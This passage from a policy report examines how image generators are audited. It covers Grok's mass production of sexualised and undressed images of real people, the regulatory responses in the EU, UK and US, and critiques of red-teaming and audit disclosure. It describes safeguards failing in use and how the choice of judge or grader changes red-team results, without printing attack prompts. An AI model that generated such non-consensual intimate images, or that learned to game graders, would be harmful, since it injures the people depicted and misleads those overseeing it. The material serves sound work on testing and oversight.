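AI Forensics collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between December 25 and January 1, along with about 20,000 images Grok had generated. According to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* (2026), 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and 81% of those people appeared to be women. About 2% showed someone who looked 18 or younger. That is only a rough guide to the number of children, because Google's Gemini estimated the ages and the category includes 18-year-olds. It is also impossible to tell from an image alone whether the person in it agreed to the edit.

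Bloomberg reported a separate count for January 5 and 6, when Grok produced about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressed images an hour, or about 160,000 a day. That was 84 times as many as the five largest deepfake sites combined. Grok's own website and app produced more explicit material than X did. AI Forensics recovered 800 items from them and judged that almost 10% were photorealistic depictions of very young people in sexual activity. The share among everything Grok made could be quite different, because the sample included only items the researchers could recover.

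xAI's first restrictions left several routes open, as the earlier comparison of apps and APIs described. On January 14, the company announced that Grok on X would no longer put real people in revealing clothes, but some users could still make such pictures afterwards. By March 19, it had limited image generation in the app and on the website to subscribers. Wired reported in June that people were still using Grok to make sexual deepfakes. A subscription may put off casual users and make the others easier to trace, but it doesn't change what the model will draw.

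Users didn't disguise their requests, so a test with volunteers' photographs would probably have exposed the problem without any search for clever wording. The pictures prove that the safeguards failed in use, but it has not been established whether xAI ran such a test, tested the feature badly, or knew about the weakness and released it anyway. The British regulator Ofcom is examining whether X properly assessed the risk of illegal content. It had made no finding when it last updated its case on October 14.

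### Investigations and lawsuits

Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok in January and restored access within about three weeks. Malaysia and the Philippines did so after the company promised or introduced new safeguards. The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes* reports that the European Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026. Those documents could show what testing took place. French investigators searched X's Paris offices in February, and in June Canada's privacy commissioner found that Grok's image generation had violated Canadian privacy law.

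In the United States, California's attorney general opened an investigation, the city of Baltimore sued xAI under consumer protection rules, and three teenagers from Tennessee sued over sexual images that a user had made from pictures of them. In Britain, Jess Asato, a member of parliament, sued over fake sexualized images of herself.

Ofcom opened its case on January 12 and has since narrowed it. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), some accounts could see pornography on X without proving their age, a fault unrelated to the reports about Grok. X fixed it, and Ofcom set aside the parts of the case about protecting children from harmful content to concentrate on illegal content. If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine X up to the greater of £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue. Ofcom has investigated for nine months without reaching a provisional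 decision, which is a long time for the people in the pictures. This delay is the main practical argument for rules that take effect before release.

### Which rules apply before release?

Most of the relevant laws deal with pictures that already exist. The table gives the position in December 2026:

| Rule | What it requires | Before or after release | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Adversarial testing and a record of it | Before and after | August 2, 2025 |
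| EU AI Act, ban on undressing systems | Adequate safeguards against intimate and child abuse images | Before and after | December 2, 2026 |
| EU AI Act, marking | A machine-readable mark in AI-generated images | In every output | August 2, 2026, or December 2, 2026 for older systems |
| UK Online Safety Act | A risk assessment, updated before a significant change | Before the change | March 16, 2025 |
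| UK code on intimate images | Matching uploads against known images, or proof that other measures work | After | September 30, 2026 |
| US Take It Down Act, criminal part | No publication of intimate images without consent | After | May 19, 2025 |
| US Take It Down Act, platforms | Removal within 48 hours of a valid request | After | May 19, 2026 |
| California frontier AI law | A published summary of tests for catastrophic risk | By release | January 1, 2026 |

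None of these rules requires the full audit described in the previous sections, with bias tests, hostile prompts, acceptable prompts and a search.

### Image models under the EU AI Act

The AI Act regulates "general-purpose" models, which can do many kinds of tasks. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, an image generator normally counts as one if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations. The developer must document how it tested the model and what it found, but can choose the tests. Developers who release a model as free, open-source software are exempt from this documentation requirement.

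The Act imposes stricter duties on developers of models that pose "systemic risk", which it presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Open-source developers are not exempt. Developers must carry out and record adversarial testing, but have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025. An image generator that is part of a large multimodal model is more likely to exceed the training threshold than a separate one. The testing has to look for very large-scale risks, so a developer might comply by testing for biological weapons risks without measuring how often its model produces gore.

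The Act also requires checks before sale for "high-risk" products, such as those used in hiring and credit scoring. This category does not include ordinary image generators. The EU has also postponed many of the category's deadlines to 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

### The EU ban on systems that undress people

The rule closest to a legal release threshold is the EU's new ban, which began to apply on December 2, 2026. It covers AI systems that make realistic intimate or sexually explicit images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse images. A developer breaks the ban if the system exists to make such images, or if they are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks adequate safeguards (quoted in Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The maximum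 fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies).

According to the introduction to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), "adequate" safeguards must match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the chance of a forbidden picture. They must also withstand foreseeable attempts to get around them, unless those attempts involve major technical changes to the system. When someone reports a way around the safeguards, the developer must respond, as far as is reasonable for that kind of release. The text expressly includes open-source releases, so these requirements still apply when users run the model on their own computers.

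The regulation doesn't require an audit, but a developer would probably struggle to demonstrate prevention without one. It also doesn't specify an acceptable failure rate. In the earlier example, a company made 1,500 edits of volunteers' photographs and saw no failures, which puts the true rate below about 0.2% if the edits are independent. We don't know whether a regulator would accept 0.2%. The European Commission has published draft guidelines on the ban and is taking comments until January 8, 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

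The ban also doesn't cover everything that caused the scandal behind it. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, which relays a report by Politico, gives a Grok picture of Sweden's deputy prime minister in a bikini as one cause of the outrage. But the regulation excludes partly nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts and depict no sexual activity, so many of the bikini pictures would be legal under it, though other laws may forbid them. An auditor who used the legal definition as the violation criterion would count these pictures as acceptable, so a developer who wants to prevent a similar scandal needs a broader criterion.

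Enforcement has started unevenly. National authorities share the work with the EU's AI Office, but UA.News reports that Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed theirs, and that eleven countries had only temporary ones. A German think tank found that nine of the EU's ten most popular undressing sites were still accessible on the first day. These sites exist to make forbidden pictures, so no audit is needed to show that they break the rule. Audits matter for general products like Grok because they can test whether the safeguards are good enough.

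A separate EU rule requires developers to mark AI-generated images so that software can recognize them. It applied from August 2, 2026 to systems released on or after that date, and from December 2 to older ones, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI omnibus final green light* (2026). The marks must be as robust as is technically feasible. An auditor can test their robustness by cropping, compressing and re-saving a sample of images, then counting how many marks a detector still finds.

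### Britain and the United States

In Britain, a service must assess the risk of illegal content and update that assessment before any significant change, which would seem to include adding a photo editor to a social network. Mann (2026), in *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*, lists this duty among the obligations at issue in Ofcom's investigation. However, because the duty is to assess risk, a company might try to meet it on paper without generating any images.

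The duty also doesn't cover many image generators. The Online Safety Act applies to a chatbot only if it lets users interact with one another, offers search or produces pornography, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*. Grok's public replies on X were covered because other users could see them. A private app that makes the same picture may be outside the Act, although the newer British offence of supplying tools for fake intimate images could apply to its developer.

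Ofcom's latest rules concern pictures after someone has made them. Since September 30, its code has recommended that services compare uploads with digital fingerprints of known intimate images. Three weeks before the deadline, Ofcom (2026) warned that services that don't do this must prove that their own measures work. Fingerprints help a woman whose picture keeps reappearing, but they can't stop the first copy of a newly generated fake, because it isn't in the database yet. In November, Ofcom's *Statement* (2026) recommended that some services also use software that detects previously unknown child abuse images, but that measure still has to go through Parliament.

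The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act doesn't require anyone to test an image generator. Most states also have laws against sexual deepfakes, and these too punish people after the event.

California goes further for the most powerful models. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish a summary of their tests for catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model, and to state how much outside evaluators were involved. This would cover a model that could help with biological weapons, but the law's definition of catastrophic risk does not include fake nudes. Another California law, which takes effect on August 2, 2026, requires the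 providers of widely used generators to mark their images and offer a free tool for detecting them.

### The case for outside auditors

Laws that require testing mostly leave it to the developer. The developer then chooses the prompts, the judge and the acceptable failure rate for a product it wants to sell. Each choice can change the result, even if the developer is honest. In the later test of ART, for example, changing the judge alone cut a high success rate to nearly zero.

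White Circle argues for outside testing on these grounds, and its search made recent image models look worse than OpenAI's own tests did. But White Circle sells AI security, so it gains customers when image generators look unsafe. An auditor paid by the developer has the opposite incentive, since it may lose its next contract if its report is harsh. Readers can take either interest into account if the audit report discloses who paid, who chose the auditor and who could edit the findings.

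Developers have good reasons for doing some of the auditing themselves. Every outsider who sees the prompts that defeat a safeguard could leak them. Finding an auditor, signing a contract and preparing access could also take most of the time between two releases. For the worst harms, the strongest reason is that the material is hard to handle safely. Sending intimate edits of volunteers to several competing auditors multiplies the chance of a leak, and most outsiders have no legal protection when the audit involves images that are illegal to create.

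An outside auditor with only public access can't replace the developer's own testers, because the auditor has to wait for the release, sees only what reaches users, and may never learn that the company changed a filter halfway through the test.

These objections count against handing the whole audit to outsiders, but they are much weaker against letting outsiders check the parts where self-interest matters most. For example, OpenAI's grader passed 2,427 images in the standard mode of Images 2.0. An outside auditor could look at a random 300 of them in OpenAI's offices, so that no image leaves the building. At 30 seconds each, that would take two and a half hours. If the auditor found no violations, the grader probably missed violations in fewer than 1% of the images, or about 24. To show that it missed only two or three, the auditor would have to look at nearly all of them, which would take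 about 20 hours.

The auditor could also write some of the prompts, keep them from the developer until the release candidate is frozen, and hold a dated copy of the failure limits. This would prevent the developer from training on those prompts or changing the limits afterwards. It adds days to a release, provided the developer has arranged access while the model is still in training.

### Two critiques of red-teaming

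Hiring outside auditors doesn't help much if nobody has defined their task. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, examined six red-teaming exercises, including those for OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2, and surveyed the research literature. They found no agreement on the scope of red-teaming or on what counts as success. Many exercises aimed only to find harmful behavior. The organizers hoped this broad aim would produce varied results, but testers with little time sometimes kept returning to the easiest harm to provoke and may have left harder ones untested.

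Reporting was just as inconsistent. Only three of the six exercises led to published examples of harmful behavior, and only one led to a published full set of 38,961 attacks. Feffer and colleagues conclude that presenting red-teaming as the answer to every risk "verges on security theater", meaning a display that reassures people without making them much safer. All this evidence comes from public accounts of tests on language models in 2023 or earlier, and they acknowledge that companies may do more in private.

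For *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues interviewed 26 people and observed three public red-teaming events, where organizers invite people to make a finished system misbehave. Because the system is already finished, they argue, the public can help find faults but has no say in what gets built or what counts as a fault. They also want red-teams to examine the organization behind the model, as military and security red-teams do, because accidents often result from ordinary working routines.

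This criticism fits the Grok case well. A red team could have shown that the photo editor would produce undressed images of people, but it would not have asked whether a social network should let strangers edit one another's photographs in public replies, which was a product decision. But consulting the public on every feature would be slow, and the people who take part may not represent those at risk. Adversarial Nibbler had that problem even with a simple online contest.

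### What an audit report should disclose

Feffer and colleagues turn their findings into a list of questions to answer before, during and after an exercise. Singh and colleagues ask broader questions about whose interests a test protects and who defines harm. The last row of the table applies these broader questions to an audit report. The right-hand column covers OpenAI's cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5.

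| What to disclose | Whose critique | OpenAI's 2026 cards |
|---|---|---|
| The version tested and its safeguards | Feffer and colleagues | Described in both |
| The harms tested | Feffer and colleagues | Totals for 2.0, nine categories for 2.5 |
| The acceptable level of risk | Feffer and colleagues | Thresholds only for biology and computer attacks |
| The resources used | Feffer and colleagues | Image counts for 2.0, no number of prompts for 2.5 |
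| Enough detail to repeat the test | Feffer and colleagues | No, because the judging rules are private |
| The repairs and how well they worked | Feffer and colleagues | New biology safeguards for 2.0, tested on 772 images, without the resulting rates |
| Who defined harm, and for whom | Singh and colleagues | OpenAI's own policies and prompts |

OpenAI's system cards are best at describing the product and worst at giving readers the information they need to dispute the audit's conclusions. OpenAI could fix much of this by publishing the violation criteria, the grader's precision and recall on a random sample, the number of prompts in each category and the failure rate that would have stopped the release. Publishing these would not give an attacker a working prompt.

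Feffer and colleagues accept that a report may leave things out, but want each omission justified. They also mention an older warning from computer security that red-teaming "is not an audit", and that people who treat it as one may share less about the weaknesses they know of. Engineers who expect everything they find to be published have a reason to stop looking. A company can reduce that incentive by letting its red team report privately to the developers during training, and starting the formal audit only once the release candidate is frozen. The published report would then cover the frozen version, including any known weaknesses the company decided to accept.
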